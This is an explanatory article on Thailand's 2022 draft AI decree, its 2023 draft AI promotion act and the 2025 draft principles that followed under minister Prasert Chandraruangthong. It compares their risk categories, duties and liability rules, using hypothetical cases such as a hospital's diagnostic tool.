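# Thailand's 2022 and 2023 draft AI laws and what became of them under Prasert Chandraruangthong

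## The 2022 draft decree to regulate AI services

In 2022 Thailand had no law specifically about artificial intelligence. Two agencies of its Ministry of Digital Economy and Society then each began drafting one. The Office of the National Digital Economy and Society Commission (ONDE), a policy office, drafted a royal decree to regulate businesses that use AI. ONDE had already written a national AI ethics guideline, which the cabinet approved in February 2021. The Electronic Transactions Development Agency (ETDA), which deals with electronic transactions and digital services, drafted an act to promote AI innovation. Neither draft became law. Chaiwut Thanakamanusorn was the minister over both agencies until 1 September 2023, when Prasert Chandraruangthong took over.

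ONDE's draft decree was modelled on the AI Act that the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed in April 2021. The proposal was risk-based, with four levels of rules that grew stricter with the harm a system could do. It would ban a few uses, such as social scoring by governments (rating people on their behaviour). High-risk systems would have to meet strict conditions before they reached the market, limited-risk systems such as chatbots would only have to be identified as AI, and all other systems would face no new duties. Norton Rose Fulbright's *Thailand's draft AI law* describes the draft decree as mirroring this structure. ETDA officials also told an information session in May 2025 that the earlier Thai drafts followed the EU framework, according to Tilleke & Gibbins' *Thailand Resumes Development of AI Regulatory Framework* (2025).

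### Why a decree and not an act

A royal decree is a rule that the executive issues under powers granted by an existing act of parliament. According to Netipatalachoochote and Pailler (2025), in *Developing Artificial Intelligence Legislation in Thailand*, a ministry issues a decree with the monarch's endorsement and without parliament's involvement, whereas an act takes longer because parliament must pass it before the monarch signs it. However, a decree can go no further than its parent act allows.

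The 2022 decree was drafted under the Electronic Transactions Act of 2001, according to *Thailand*, a briefing by the Baker McKenzie lawyers Buranatrevedhya and Saekow. The government had just taken a similar approach to digital platforms. In October 2021 the cabinet approved a draft decree requiring platforms, in Thailand and abroad, to notify the government before operating. Its stated aims were to maintain financial and commercial stability and prevent damage to the public, Reuters reported in *Thailand to regulate digital platform service businesses* (2021).

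Kowpatanakit and Bunaramrueang (2024), law professors at Chulalongkorn University in Bangkok, cite two decrees from 2022 as precedents in *Regulation on Artificial Intelligence Deployment*. One is the resulting platform decree, and the other requires digital identity services to hold a licence. They conclude that Thailand could set minimum rules for AI in the same way, without a new act. Neither they nor Buranatrevedhya and Saekow name the section of the 2001 Act that would have authorised an AI decree, so the limits of the power are hard to state. The precedents suggest that a decree could require a class of business to notify the state or obtain its permission, and could provide for supervision afterwards. Kowpatanakit and Bunaramrueang note that ETDA's project ended in a proposal for an act because it also covered matters such as a testing centre and data sharing. Their own proposal needed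 only general preventive rules.

They argue that such rules would fill a gap in Thai law. They sort regulation by whether it applies before or after harm occurs, and by whether it covers everyone or a single industry. Thailand already had general laws that applied after harm occurred, such as tort and computer crime law, and industries had their own rules, but no law set a minimum standard of prevention for AI across all industries. On timing, they cite the Collingridge dilemma, named after the writer David Collingridge: a new technology is easy to change early on, but its effects become known only once it is hard to change. Their example is the internet, whose open and unsecured design helped it grow quickly in the 1980s but later left it exposed to attacks and fraud. They propose assessing risks early, which they stress is different from licensing each system.

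### Who wrote the draft, and when

The article by Kowpatanakit and Bunaramrueang also helps to show where the draft decree came from, because it adapts part of a 2022 project that prepared AI regulations, measures and standards for ONDE. The article never mentions ONDE's draft by name, but Netipatalachoochote and Pailler report that ONDE drafted the decree with Chula Unisearch, a research body at Chulalongkorn, and scholars from the university's law faculty. Kowpatanakit and Bunaramrueang also belong to the team that wrote the voluntary *Thailand Artificial Intelligence Guidelines 1.0* (โชคสุวัฒนสกุล, บุญอร่ามเรือง and colleagues, 2022). The team explains there that it took on the ONDE project while writing the guidelines and linked the two. The project's study recommended a decree under the 2001 Act, which is the form ONDE's draft took. The study almost certainly informed the draft, though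 it is unclear how much of the scholars' wording ONDE kept.

There was one draft, in preparation by April 2022 and open to public comment in October, but sources date it differently. ทฤษฎิคุณ and อำพนกิจวิวัฒน์ (2025), of the Thailand Development Research Institute, a policy think tank, place it in April in *การเดินหน้ากฎหมายปัญญาประดิษฐ์ของไทย* (roughly, "moving Thailand's AI law forward"). They are referring to the period in which ONDE studied the question and prepared a text. Law firms usually date the draft to October because they count from the public hearing, which Netipatalachoochote and Pailler date to 18 and 19 October 2022, after seven workshops.

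Between those dates, on 26 July 2022, the cabinet approved a national AI plan for 2022 to 2027. The plan did not stop the decree, since ONDE held its hearing three months later and one of the plan's own targets was at least one AI regulation by 2027. ทฤษฎิคุณ and อำพนกิจวิวัฒน์ still treat the plan as another change in Thai AI policy, because it stressed economic development and led to ETDA's draft.

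### What counted as AI

The draft decree defined an AI system as a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions affecting real or virtual environments, for objectives that humans set. Tilleke & Gibbins' *Key Concerns and Provisions in Thailand's Draft AI Regulation* (2023) adds that the definition covered systems with different levels of autonomy and listed the relevant techniques: machine learning, logic-based and knowledge-based methods, statistical methods, Bayesian estimation (updating probabilities as evidence comes in), and search and optimisation.

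The draft's definition of AI looks like two foreign texts joined together. The first half matches, nearly word for word, the definition published in 2019 by the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies. The list of techniques matches the first annex of the European Commission's 2021 proposal. Kowpatanakit and Bunaramrueang reproduce both texts and argue that neither the technique nor the complexity of a system should decide whether a regulator treats it as AI. The definition was very broad because it included statistical methods and search, which much ordinary business software uses, so the draft relied on its risk categories to narrow its scope.

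The law firm's summary omits the word "content", which the European Commission's definition listed among the outputs of an AI system, along with predictions, recommendations and decisions. The drafters presumably still meant to include systems that generate content, since the draft decree had rules for deepfakes.

### Four prohibited practices

Tilleke & Gibbins lists four kinds of system that the draft decree would have banned:

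- systems that use subliminal techniques, below the threshold of awareness, to influence behaviour
- systems for social scoring
- systems that access sensitive personal information such as age or disability
- systems that identify people remotely by their biometric data, in real time, in public places

Read literally, the third item would have banned any system that handles a person's age, including much of the software in hospitals, schools and insurance offices. Buranatrevedhya and Saekow describe a narrower rule, against AI that exploits people's vulnerabilities, with disability and childhood as the examples. That version is probably nearer to what the drafters intended. The two lawyers also mention that the bans allowed exceptions in limited cases, but they do not say which.

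The list may not have been final either. According to ทฤษฎิคุณ and อำพนกิจวิวัฒน์, the draft gave a state agency the power to decide which types of AI were banned. Officials could then have extended the bans without returning to the cabinet for a new decree, and businesses would have been less sure what was allowed.

### High-risk systems

Most of the draft's duties fell on high-risk services. Article 8 covered services whose AI systems might cause unfair discrimination or affect a person's rights and liberties, as specified in Annex C. Buranatrevedhya and Saekow give critical infrastructure, medical devices and autonomous vehicles as examples. ทฤษฎิคุณ and อำพนกิจวิวัฒน์ add surveillance and face recognition, which suggests that face recognition not covered by the ban on real-time use in public would have stayed legal under supervision.

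The draft decree used a list to identify high-risk systems, whereas the Chulalongkorn team's own guidelines classify a system as high-risk if it scores high enough in a risk assessment. A list is easier for businesses to check and officials to enforce, but it goes out of date faster.

A provider, the party that develops or supplies a system, had to register a high-risk system with the authority before offering it. The authority then issued a mark of compliance, which the provider did not have to display. The provider also had to maintain what the draft called appropriate measures throughout the life of the service. Netipatalachoochote and Pailler describe these as risk management, data governance, technical documentation, event logs, guidance for deployers, human oversight and monitoring. A provider could devise the measures itself or rely on outside documents, and had to correct a system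 that fell short. The Commission's proposal had a very similar list.

The deployer, the party that puts the system to use, had lighter duties. It had to monitor the system according to the provider's instructions, keep its logs and report risks of national importance. Deployers and providers shared responsibility for the appropriate measures so far as each had control. A single provision required importers and distributors to check that a system was registered and lawful, and to act if it was not. This division of roles is also European. The glossary in the guidelines by โชคสุวัฒนสกุล and colleagues defines provider, importer, distributor and user much as the Commission did, and one of its entries still includes an article number from the European text.

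Lawyers disagree on whether the draft decree required a conformity assessment, which checks before launch that a system meets the legal requirements. Tilleke & Gibbins reported in May 2023 that high-risk systems had to undergo one. Netipatalachoochote and Pailler write that the draft included no such duty, and count this among its main weaknesses. Their account is the only one that sets out each party's duties, but it needs to be read with some care because several of its footnotes on the Thai provisions lead to papers on unrelated subjects such as rice growing and plastic waste.

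Two other summaries tend to support their reading. Buranatrevedhya and Saekow mention registration and "some obligations", and a later Baker McKenzie survey by Timrat, Asavathongkul and Wijitvongtong (2025), in *Technology M&A 2025*, summarizes the high-risk duties as registration and risk management. Norton Rose Fulbright (2023) lists "Monitoring and Assessment of Compliance" among the subjects of the draft, which may be what Tilleke & Gibbins had in mind. The draft probably let the authority examine compliance but did not make a provider prove it before launch. If so, the lack of a pre-launch test was its largest departure from the Commission's proposal, which required high-risk systems to pass one.

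Netipatalachoochote and Pailler compare the draft with the EU AI Act as adopted in 2024, so other differences they find are weaker evidence of the drafters' intentions. They regret, for instance, that Thai deployers had no duty to assess a system's impact on fundamental rights. The Commission's 2021 text did not include this duty, which the European Parliament added during negotiations, so the Thai drafters can hardly have decided to drop it.

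### Chatbots and deepfakes

Limited-risk systems did not need to be registered, but a system designed to interact with people had to let them know that they were dealing with AI. Buranatrevedhya and Saekow name chatbots, deepfakes and AI used for impersonation as the systems concerned, and Netipatalachoochote and Pailler add biometric identification. The draft placed no duties on systems below this level, which is why summaries count three levels in the Thai text and four in the European one, where the fourth level carries no obligations.

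### Foreign providers, exemptions and penalties

The draft decree required providers abroad that served users in Thailand, for payment or free, to appoint a local representative and comply with the registration rules. The ministry had already dealt with this kind of rule, since the platform decree that the cabinet approved in 2021 also covered foreign businesses. Covering them mattered more for AI, because otherwise the decree would have burdened Thai firms but not their foreign competitors.

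Services that an industry regulator already supervised could be exempt from the decree if they were under rules that ensured at least as much transparency and fairness as the decree did. Tilleke & Gibbins names the Bank of Thailand and the Securities and Exchange Commission as such regulators. A bank would therefore have been exempt only if its own regulator had written adequate rules on AI. This fits the plan in the Chulalongkorn study, in which the decree set minimum standards and each regulator added to them. Kowpatanakit and Bunaramrueang expected the transport department to do so for driverless cars, for example, and the civil aviation office for drones.

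Buranatrevedhya and Saekow list administrative fines, suspension of the service and orders to pay compensation as sanctions for breaches. On their account, running a business without the required registration was also a crime under the 2001 Act itself, whether or not the system had harmed anybody. They give no amounts.

### Objections

At the time of the hearing, the Artificial Intelligence Entrepreneur Association of Thailand feared that the final decree would depart from the academic draft and follow the ministry's preferences instead, according to Netipatalachoochote and Pailler. A decree raises this worry more than an act does, because no parliamentary committee reviews the text after the hearing. Tilleke & Gibbins noted that the draft also left the detailed criteria and procedures for each kind of service to later sub-regulations, so a firm reading it in October 2022 could not have worked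 out what compliance would cost.

Later critics take opposing views. ทฤษฎิคุณ and อำพนกิจวิวัฒน์ warn that strict European-style rules could hold back Thai AI development and leave the country dependent on foreign technology. They add that Thai digital regulations were already multiplying and overlapping. They do not quantify the harm they predict. Their warning also applies better to the EU's law than to the draft decree, which imposed lighter requirements on providers and covered foreign firms too. Still, registration and paperwork burden a start-up more than a multinational, and the draft included nothing to offset that burden for small firms.

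Netipatalachoochote and Pailler think the draft was too loose. It required "appropriate measures" without saying how to assess them, which in their view gave businesses flexibility at the expense of legal certainty and left users with weaker protection. A small company may also find vague duties more expensive than precise ones, because it has to pay a lawyer to interpret them.

The decree did not move forward after the hearing. In July 2023, when ETDA's draft promotion act was also in circulation, Norton Rose Fulbright described the timetable for both drafts as uncertain.

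## The 2023 draft act to promote AI, and how it differed

ETDA's draft grew out of the national AI plan of July 2022, which was mainly about the economy. The plan aimed for an "ecosystem" that would promote AI and so improve the economy and quality of life by 2027, according to NECTEC's *The Cabinet approved the (Draft) Thailand National AI Strategy and Action Plan*. NECTEC, the National Electronics and Computer Technology Center, is a state research centre whose director helped present the plan to the cabinet.

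The digital ministry wrote the plan with the higher education and science ministry. In their January 2022 text, they noted that Thailand ranked 60th in a 2020 index of governments' readiness for AI, partly because it lacked a national plan. Most of their nine targets concerned growth. They wanted 30,000 more people working in AI within six years, 100 prototypes from research, 600 organisations using AI, and benefits worth 48 billion baht in 2027. Only one target, a single AI law or regulation, required legislation.

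However, the plan supported both regulation and promotion. The first of its five strategies called for laws to encourage the ethical use of AI and prevent misuse, and for a body to enforce them. The fifth called for a sandbox for AI businesses. ONDE's decree would have served the first strategy at least as well as an act to promote AI would, so the plan alone does not explain why a second draft appeared.

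At its first meeting, in 2022, the National AI Committee, the steering body provided for in the plan, resolved that the state should support the creation of AI and build a complete ecosystem for it. It added that lawmaking should be appropriate and careful, should not obstruct development and should help to promote the ecosystem. ทฤษฎิคุณ and อำพนกิจวิวัฒน์ quote the Thai wording. *Navigating Thailand's AI Law*, the English version of their article, published under the romanised names Trisadikoon and Umponkitviwat, paraphrases the resolution as a call for flexible rules and takes it as a sign that Thailand was leaning towards promotion.

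The Thai wording is more guarded than the paraphrase. Drafters were warned against obstructing AI, but they could still regulate it. ETDA's draft fits that reading, since it mostly offered businesses help but kept some powers to control them.

### Drafting and consultation

ETDA worked on the draft with the law firm Baker McKenzie and Thammasat University's law faculty, according to Netipatalachoochote and Pailler. The project produced the draft promotion act and two announcements, one on the sandbox and one on risk assessment. Announcements are subordinate rules, and these would have filled in the act's details. Buranatrevedhya and Saekow, who wrote the fullest comparison of the two Thai drafts, are Baker McKenzie lawyers. They were well placed to know what the 2023 draft contained, but their firm had also helped to produce it.

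The first consultation ran from 30 March to 13 April 2023, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Opened consultation on Draft Artificial Intelligence Promotion and Support Act*. ETDA then revised the draft and consulted again in the middle of the year. Netipatalachoochote and Pailler date the two hearings to 11 April 2022 and 10 August 2023. The 2022 date is almost certainly an error for 2023, because 11 April 2023 falls within the first consultation and the other accounts say the draft first appeared in early 2023. The August hearing took place three weeks before Prasert became minister.

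### Help for AI businesses

The draft would have created an AI Innovation Promotion Committee to make policy, set standards and support AI businesses. ทฤษฎิคุณ and อำพนกิจวิวัฒน์ describe registration, advice and testing as part of the committee's work, but Buranatrevedhya and Saekow write that businesses would register with ETDA. The committee would probably have set policy and left ETDA to run the services.

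Registration under the draft act worked very differently from that under the draft decree. An AI business that registered with ETDA became eligible for benefits such as the "AI Clinic", an advice service. ETDA had already opened an AI Governance Clinic with NECTEC and its parent agency in November 2022, so the act would probably have given an existing service a legal basis. Netipatalachoochote and Pailler also list access to testing centres and to data for training AI systems among the benefits. Nothing in these accounts suggests that a business had to register before it could trade.

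The testing centres were the draft's version of a sandbox, a supervised setting in which a firm may test a product under relaxed rules. A business would have tried out its system there and asked the regulator for recommendations before launching it more widely. The announcement on the sandbox explained how to apply.

It is less clear which rules the sandbox would have relaxed. The promotion act imposed few duties, so an exemption from them would have helped little. A start-up testing a medical or financial product would have gained much more from a temporary exemption from that industry's rules, but none of the accounts mentions a power to grant one. Trisadikoon and Umponkitviwat, discussing sandboxes as a policy option, assume that firms would still obey existing laws such as the data privacy law. If so, the main benefit would have been advice and a place to test.

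The draft also encouraged public bodies and companies to share data, provided they did so securely and fairly. This would have mattered most to small Thai developers, who cannot easily collect large sets of Thai-language text or hospital records. A separate provision protected confidential information that AI providers submitted to the state. Without it, a company might have hesitated to use a testing centre run by officials who also advised its competitors.

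### Consumer protection and control

The draft promoted AI but also placed obligations on businesses, for instance through its standard contract terms. Norton Rose Fulbright describes these as templates that would lower the cost of doing business for early-stage projects. A start-up could have saved legal fees by copying them. Buranatrevedhya and Saekow write that the draft required certain minimum contents, which businesses had to disclose to the public, and that it aimed to prevent unfair, discriminatory clauses. ทฤษฎิคุณ and อำพนกิจวิวัฒน์ add that the terms would define the service provider's responsibility. A provider that preferred to disclaim all liability might have found such terms a burden.

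Accounts of risk assessment also differ. Trisadikoon and Umponkitviwat write that the draft "mandates AI transparency, bias prevention, and user safety", but only in the English version of their text, not the Thai. According to Buranatrevedhya and Saekow, regulators "may prescribe" criteria and methods, based on AI ethics principles, as guidance for certain parties. The title of the accompanying announcement also included the word "guideline". The assessment was therefore probably voluntary for most businesses, at least at first.

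The draft act's clearest regulatory power would have let regulators list AI systems that businesses could operate only under strict supervision. Regulators would have attached additional obligations to the listed systems and could have extended the list to operators abroad that served users in Thailand. This was also risk-based regulation, but the draft decree had an annex of high-risk services from the start, whereas the promotion act left regulators to decide which systems to list. A long list could have brought what was otherwise a support programme close to the decree.

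ETDA could also order a service provider to correct its conduct if its service fell below the necessary quality. Buranatrevedhya and Saekow describe this power without limiting it to systems on the list, so it may have covered ordinary AI services too.

Finally, the draft created a fund to compensate people harmed by AI when nobody could identify the party responsible. This can happen because one company may train a model, another adapt it and a third put it to use, and a victim may be unable to show whose error caused the harm. The accounts of the fund do not explain who would have paid into it, whether it capped payments, or how hard a victim had to look for a responsible party before claiming. According to Digital Policy Alert, the draft also raised the possibility that Thailand might need new laws to define AI's legal status if AI ever became capable of holding rights and responsibilities.

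### The two drafts compared

The entries on the draft promotion act come from lawyers' and researchers' descriptions of it, so "none described" means only that those descriptions mention no such rule.

| | Draft decree (2022) | Draft promotion act (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Royal decree under the Electronic Transactions Act of 2001 | Separate act of parliament |
| Purpose | To prevent harm from AI services | To help AI businesses grow, with some protection for consumers |
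| Meaning of registration | A condition for offering a high-risk system | A way to obtain support from ETDA |
| Bans | Four kinds of system, with limited exceptions | None described |
| Duties | Risk management, records and human oversight for high-risk systems; disclosure for chatbots and deepfakes | Minimum contract terms; additional duties for systems under strict supervision |
| Foreign firms | Local representative and registration rules for providers serving users in Thailand | Within reach if regulators extended the strict-supervision list to them |
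| Liability | Provider and deployer shared responsibility for safeguards; compensation orders | Contract terms defined the provider's responsibility; a fund for harm with no identifiable responsible party |
| Sanctions | Fines, suspension, and criminal liability for operating without registration | Corrective orders; no fines or criminal penalties described |
| Regulator | A "competent authority", with exemptions for services under adequate industry rules | The promotion committee and ETDA |

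The drafts differed so much partly because their drafters were addressing different questions. Kowpatanakit and Bunaramrueang, whose work for ONDE probably fed into the decree, deliberately limit their article to assessing and managing risk, and leave promotion and investment for separate treatment. ETDA's team started with promotion and added safeguards.

Thailand could legally have adopted both drafts, since the 2022 draft was a decree under an existing act and the 2023 draft was a new act, although ทฤษฎิคุณ and อำพนกิจวิวัฒน์ present them as a choice between two directions for Thai policy. But the two would have overlapped in practice. A company with a high-risk product might have had to register under the decree for permission to sell it, register again with ETDA for help in developing it, and check two separate lists of risky systems.

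### An example: a diagnostic tool in a Thai hospital

Suppose a foreign company with no office in Thailand sells a Thai hospital a tool that marks possible tumours on chest X-rays. A year later the tool misses a tumour, the radiologist relies on the result, and the patient's treatment starts too late.

As a medical device, the tool would very likely have counted as high-risk under the draft decree. The company would have had to appoint a representative in Thailand and register the tool before offering it. It would also have had to manage the tool's risks, document how it worked and provide for human oversight. The hospital, as deployer, would have had to monitor the tool according to the company's instructions and keep its logs. The patient could later have used those logs to help establish whether the tool or the radiologist made the first mistake.

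If the tool used the patient's age, it is unclear whether it would have been allowed, because the ban on systems that access sensitive information would, read literally, have prohibited it. The decree might also not have applied at all, because it would have exempted services under adequate industry rules. Tilleke & Gibbins names only financial regulators as examples, so it is unclear whether a medical regulator would have qualified. Even if it had, ordinary rules on medical devices deal mainly with safety and performance, so they might have fallen short on transparency and fairness.

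After the missed tumour, the authority could have ordered the company to correct the tool, suspended the service or ordered compensation. It is unclear how easily the patient could have obtained such an order, or whether a lawsuit under general Thai law would have been quicker.

Under the draft promotion act, the company apparently could have sold the tool without registering. It might still have registered to test the tool on Thai patients' X-rays, which would have been useful if it had trained the tool mostly on patients elsewhere. It is unclear from the accounts whether a company without a Thai office could register. The company would have had additional duties only if regulators had put diagnostic tools on the strict-supervision list and extended the list to operators abroad. Otherwise, the main safeguards would have been the minimum contract terms and ETDA's power to order corrections,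 though such orders would have been hard to enforce against a company with no presence in the country.

Those contract terms would have governed the sale to the hospital, to which the patient was not a party. The fund might not have helped the patient either. The patient knows who made the tool, who used it and who read the X-ray, and the dispute is over which of them was at fault. The accounts do not give the wording that would determine whether this counts as a case with no identifiable responsible party. If a court blamed the foreign company and it refused to pay, the fund would apparently not have helped, because the responsible party was known.

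The decree would therefore have done more to prevent the mistake, unless the exemption applied. The promotion act might have led to a better tool for Thai patients, but only if the company accepted the offer of testing.

### The software industry's comments

BSA, a trade group for software companies, filed comments on 18 August 2023, eight days after the second hearing. *BSA Comments on Draft Bill on Promotion and Support of National Artificial Intelligence Innovation* covered both the draft act and ETDA's accompanying notification on criteria and methods for risk assessment. BSA expressed appreciation for the government's leadership in drafting acts to promote and support AI innovation.

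BSA's welcome fits the draft, most of which offered businesses something. But trade groups usually open a filing with thanks, so the welcome is weak evidence that software companies accepted the whole draft. BSA also discussed the notification, which suggests that its members cared about how risk assessment would work in practice, even if the notification was only guidance.

BSA set out more clearly what it wanted from a Thai AI law in *BSA Recommendations for Draft Principles of the Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which concerned a different text. It asked for a risk-based approach that followed international practice and focused on high-risk uses, and for an exception for text and data mining, the bulk copying of material so that software can analyse it. The 2023 draft would have partly met the first request because its additional duties applied only to listed systems, but a company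 could not have known in advance which systems regulators would list.

The draft would have done less to meet the second request. Its data-sharing scheme might have given developers more material, but no account of the draft mentions a copyright exception. Even after both drafts had appeared, Buranatrevedhya and Saekow described the legal grounds for mining copyrighted and personal data as a problem for developers.

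### The fundamental rights critique

Netipatalachoochote and Pailler make the opposite complaint, arguing that Thailand's approach favours business and protects fundamental rights less than the EU's does. They do not object to promoting AI as such, and they think stronger protection would also make Thai AI businesses more competitive by increasing trust, though they offer no measurements of that effect.

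Part of Netipatalachoochote and Pailler's case concerns the research behind the laws. The EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights studied AI in four areas, including predictive policing and health services, and drew on 91 expert interviews. Thailand has no body with a specific mandate to study how AI affects rights, and they find that its preparatory work was mostly about business. This describes ETDA's project fairly, but ONDE's less so. Kowpatanakit and Bunaramrueang name the main social concerns about AI as privacy and surveillance, bias and discrimination, and the role of human judgment, all of which bear on fundamental rights.

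The rest of the case compares duties for high-risk systems, and it covers the decree in detail but the promotion act hardly at all. One objection is that the decree did not require providers to assess and register systems they considered not to be high-risk. The corresponding EU duty applies only to providers who claim an exception for a system in a category on the EU's high-risk list. If the Thai decree allowed no such exception, every listed system had to be registered, and the lack of this duty would not have weakened the decree much.

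Their point about modified systems is stronger. Under the EU AI Act, a party that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the provider's duties, but the Thai decree had no such rule. If the hospital in the example had retrained the tool on its own X-rays, the decree would not clearly have made it responsible for testing the new version. Deployers shared responsibility with providers, which might have covered the hospital's changes, but the hospital would have had to work out for itself what that responsibility required. The decree also lacked the EU's requirements for a quality management system and for accessibility.

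The critique applies more strongly to the promotion act. Suppose a recruitment tool wrongly rejects women. Under the decree, the tool might have counted as high-risk because it could cause unfair discrimination, and its provider would have had to manage that risk before any woman applied. Under the promotion act, the tool would have faced additional duties only if regulators had listed it. The contract terms would probably have done little for a rejected applicant because she had no contract with the tool's maker, and the fund would probably have done little because she could identify both the maker and the employer.

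The fund is still a protection that the EU AI Act lacks. It could have helped people who suffered a measurable loss and could not find out who caused it. It was poorly suited to breaches of privacy or equal treatment, where the victim may never learn that an AI system was involved.

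## From two drafts to one set of principles under Prasert, 2023 to 2025

Prasert Chandraruangthong ran the digital ministry from 1 September 2023 to 19 September 2025, first under Prime Minister Srettha Thavisin and then under Paetongtarn Shinawatra. He also became a deputy prime minister in September 2024. He inherited two draft AI laws from two agencies under his ministry, and neither draft advanced for months.

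The agencies were still working separately in the spring of 2024, shortly after the European Parliament approved the EU's AI Act. Putchapong Nodthaisong, who headed ONDE, said that by the end of May a subcommittee would discuss drafting AI regulations to penalise breaches of AI ethics, according to The Thaiger's *Thailand gears up for stricter AI regulations, eyeing legal framework*. ETDA was still developing its promotion draft, which now included a certification scheme with a logo for products that met AI standards.

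Chaichana Mitrpant, ETDA's executive director, cited a joint study with Thammasat University on Europe and Brazil. He said both had effectively prohibited high-risk AI while encouraging development in sandboxes. This was not quite right about Europe, where the AI Act bans a few practices and allows high-risk systems under conditions. But Chaichana was already describing a law that would both restrict high-risk AI and encourage development.

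Lawyers at Baker McKenzie, which had helped write the promotion draft, were wary of regulation. Pattaraphan Paiboon thought comprehensive rules might be premature while Thai businesses were only starting to use AI. Dhiraphol Suwanprateep suggested that any regulation should begin with generative AI, as China's had.

### The June 2024 meeting

In June 2024 Prasert chaired a meeting that cleared ETDA to proceed with its review of a draft AI law. The meeting also approved ETDA's AI governance guidelines for the public and private sectors and a new subcommittee to promote an AI-driven economy, though both still needed cabinet approval. MLex's *Thailand to proceed with review of draft AI legislation* (2024), a regulatory news summary, bases this account on a statement from ONDE.

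MLex does not specify which draft ETDA was to review, but it was probably ETDA's own, the promotion act. Either way, the decision, which ONDE announced, left ETDA in charge. Later accounts of the planned law name only ETDA as the drafter.

### Guidelines before a law

The ministry then concentrated on guidelines, which are voluntary for companies. When it launched a set for generative AI in autumn 2024, Prasert called them "another important step in creating a balance" between using the technology and managing its risks, as quoted in the Bangkok Post's *DES Ministry unveils latest GenAI guidelines*. He also cited a survey in which 73.3% of respondents were considering using AI, up from 56.6% a year earlier, but only 17.8% already used it.

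Sak Segkhoonthod, a senior adviser at ETDA's AI Governance Center, explained in the Bangkok Post's *Ins and outs of AI governance* why Thailand had no AI law. He said the technology was changing fast and "overregulating it could disrupt the ecosystem". He thought Thailand might have one "in the next few years".

Sak gave a longer estimate to Yoo (2024), in *Thailand turns pro-AI development after Big Tech, China investment rush*. He said Thailand had been close to adopting a mainly regulatory law until a few months earlier, but would now wait "four or five years" because generative AI had changed the worldwide debate and its benefits looked much more tangible. Yoo also links the change to plans by Microsoft, Huawei and others to build data centres in Thailand.

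Thailand does not seem to have been close to adopting a law, since neither draft had got past public hearings and the June meeting had only cleared a review. The investment explanation is plausible but weakly supported, because both drafts dealt with AI services rather than data centres, and Yoo reports no investor objecting to them. Waiting four or five years would also have missed the national plan's target of at least one AI law or regulation by 2027.

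In March 2025 Trisadikoon and Umponkitviwat wrote that the government had still not chosen between regulating AI and promoting it. They thought it might need a "third approach", a law that would limit AI applications dangerous to human life and safety, offer guidance on handling the risks and address the problems of particular industries. Non-binding ethical principles could shape practice more generally. They did not propose combining the two drafts, and they said the idea needed further study.

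### The draft principles of May 2025

ETDA presented its draft principles about six weeks later, on 2 May. It had compared foreign laws and looked for gaps in Thai law, work that presumably began well before the article appeared. The principles described what an AI law should contain but included no statutory text.

ETDA took comments until 9 June, according to Tilleke & Gibbins and MLex's *Thailand opens public consultation on revised AI regulatory framework* (2025). Digital Policy Alert's *Electronic Transactions Development Agency closed consultation on Principles of Artificial Intelligence Act* gives 23 June as the closing date. ETDA may have reopened or extended the consultation, although a Bangkok Post report on 15 June described it as over.

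#### Who decides what is risky

The principles had two main risk categories. Norton Rose Fulbright describes prohibited AI as systems whose harm nobody can mitigate, and high-risk AI as systems that may affect fundamental rights or public safety but remain legal under strict duties. Regulators for each industry would list the systems in both categories through subordinate rules, not in the act. A central enforcement agency would coordinate the regulators and cover areas that had none.

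The reasoning was that a banking regulator, say, understands credit scoring better than a parliamentary drafter does. Regulators could also update their lists without amending the act. But a company could not have told from the act whether its product was legal, and two regulators might have treated similar tools differently.

#### Duties and the standard of care

Providers of high-risk AI would have to manage its risks, report serious incidents and, if based abroad, appoint a legal representative in Thailand. For risk management, ETDA pointed to existing frameworks such as the international AI management standard ISO/IEC 42001 and one from the US standards institute NIST.

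A provider that fell short of the prescribed standards would not automatically have broken the law, but if the failure caused harm, it could be liable for a wrongful act, the Thai equivalent of a tort. Tilleke & Gibbins calls this a "duty of care" boundary, meant to guide judges as well as officials.

In the case of the foreign company whose X-ray tool missed a tumour in a Thai hospital, the patient could have argued in court that the company had ignored accepted ways of managing risk, provided a regulator had listed such tools as high-risk. The patient would presumably still have had to prove that this caused the delay in treatment. The 2022 decree relied more on checks before launch, since it required the company to register the tool before offering it.

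The hospital, as deployer, would have had to keep a person in charge of the tool, keep logs, ensure the quality of the X-rays fed into it and cooperate with any investigation. It could have been liable if it used the tool with less care than is expected of professionals. It would also have had to notify patients, though accounts differ on when. Tilleke & Gibbins describes a duty to notify people whenever a system may affect their rights or interests, which could cover every patient whose scan the tool read. The Phuket News' *New AI law wins government support* (2025), which carries the Bangkok Post report, describes a duty to tell people that damage came from AI, which would cover far fewer patients.

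#### Human responsibility for what AI does

Under the principles, AI was a tool, and a human was always responsible for its actions, even when nobody had intervened. Developers and users could not escape liability just by calling the system unpredictable. According to Norton Rose Fulbright, AI would have no legal personality. The principles were firmer on this than the promotion draft, which had raised the possibility of one day defining AI's legal status.

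ETDA also included a principle of "nondiscrimination", under which nobody could deny legal effect to a contract or an official decision merely because AI had produced it, unless a specific provision allowed this. The principle did not address bias against people.

There was an exception for unexpected actions. Suppose a shop's pricing system offers a new laptop for one baht. As Tilleke & Gibbins describes the rule, the shop could get out of the sale if it could not reasonably have foreseen the offer and the buyer knew or could have known it was an error. The exception protects a party from a bad bargain, but it would not obviously help a provider whose system had injured somebody.

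#### Notice, explanation and appeal

ETDA was considering three rights for people affected by AI decisions: to know that AI was in use, to have the decision explained and to contest it, possibly before a human. Norton Rose Fulbright writes as if everyone subject to an AI decision would have these rights, but Tilleke & Gibbins says they were still under consideration and might apply only to high-risk AI. Global Law Experts' *AI* also ties them to high-risk systems and considers them inspired by laws such as the EU's.

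The rights would have filled a gap in Thailand's data protection law, which, as UNESCO's *Thailand Artificial Intelligence Readiness Assessment Report* (2025) points out, gives people no right to object to automated decisions. They would also have partly answered the complaint by Netipatalachoochote and Pailler that the Thai drafts neglected fundamental rights. But they might not have helped a person refused a loan by a system that no regulator had listed.

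According to Global Law Experts, the principles would also require companies to label AI-generated content, and ETDA was exploring criminal penalties for misuse such as deepfakes and false election material.

#### Data mining and the sandbox

The principles proposed a copyright exception for text and data mining, which BSA also wanted. Rightsholders could still opt their works out of commercial mining. UNESCO's report noted that Thai copyright law did not make clear whether existing exceptions covered AI training, and it recommended defining an exception for data mining.

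The sandbox proposals were more specific than those known from the 2023 draft. A company would sign an agreement with the agency supervising the test. It could then reuse personal data collected for another purpose, such as old patient records, if the new system served the public interest. A participant acting in good faith would not face penalties for harm during the experiment but would remain liable for civil damages.

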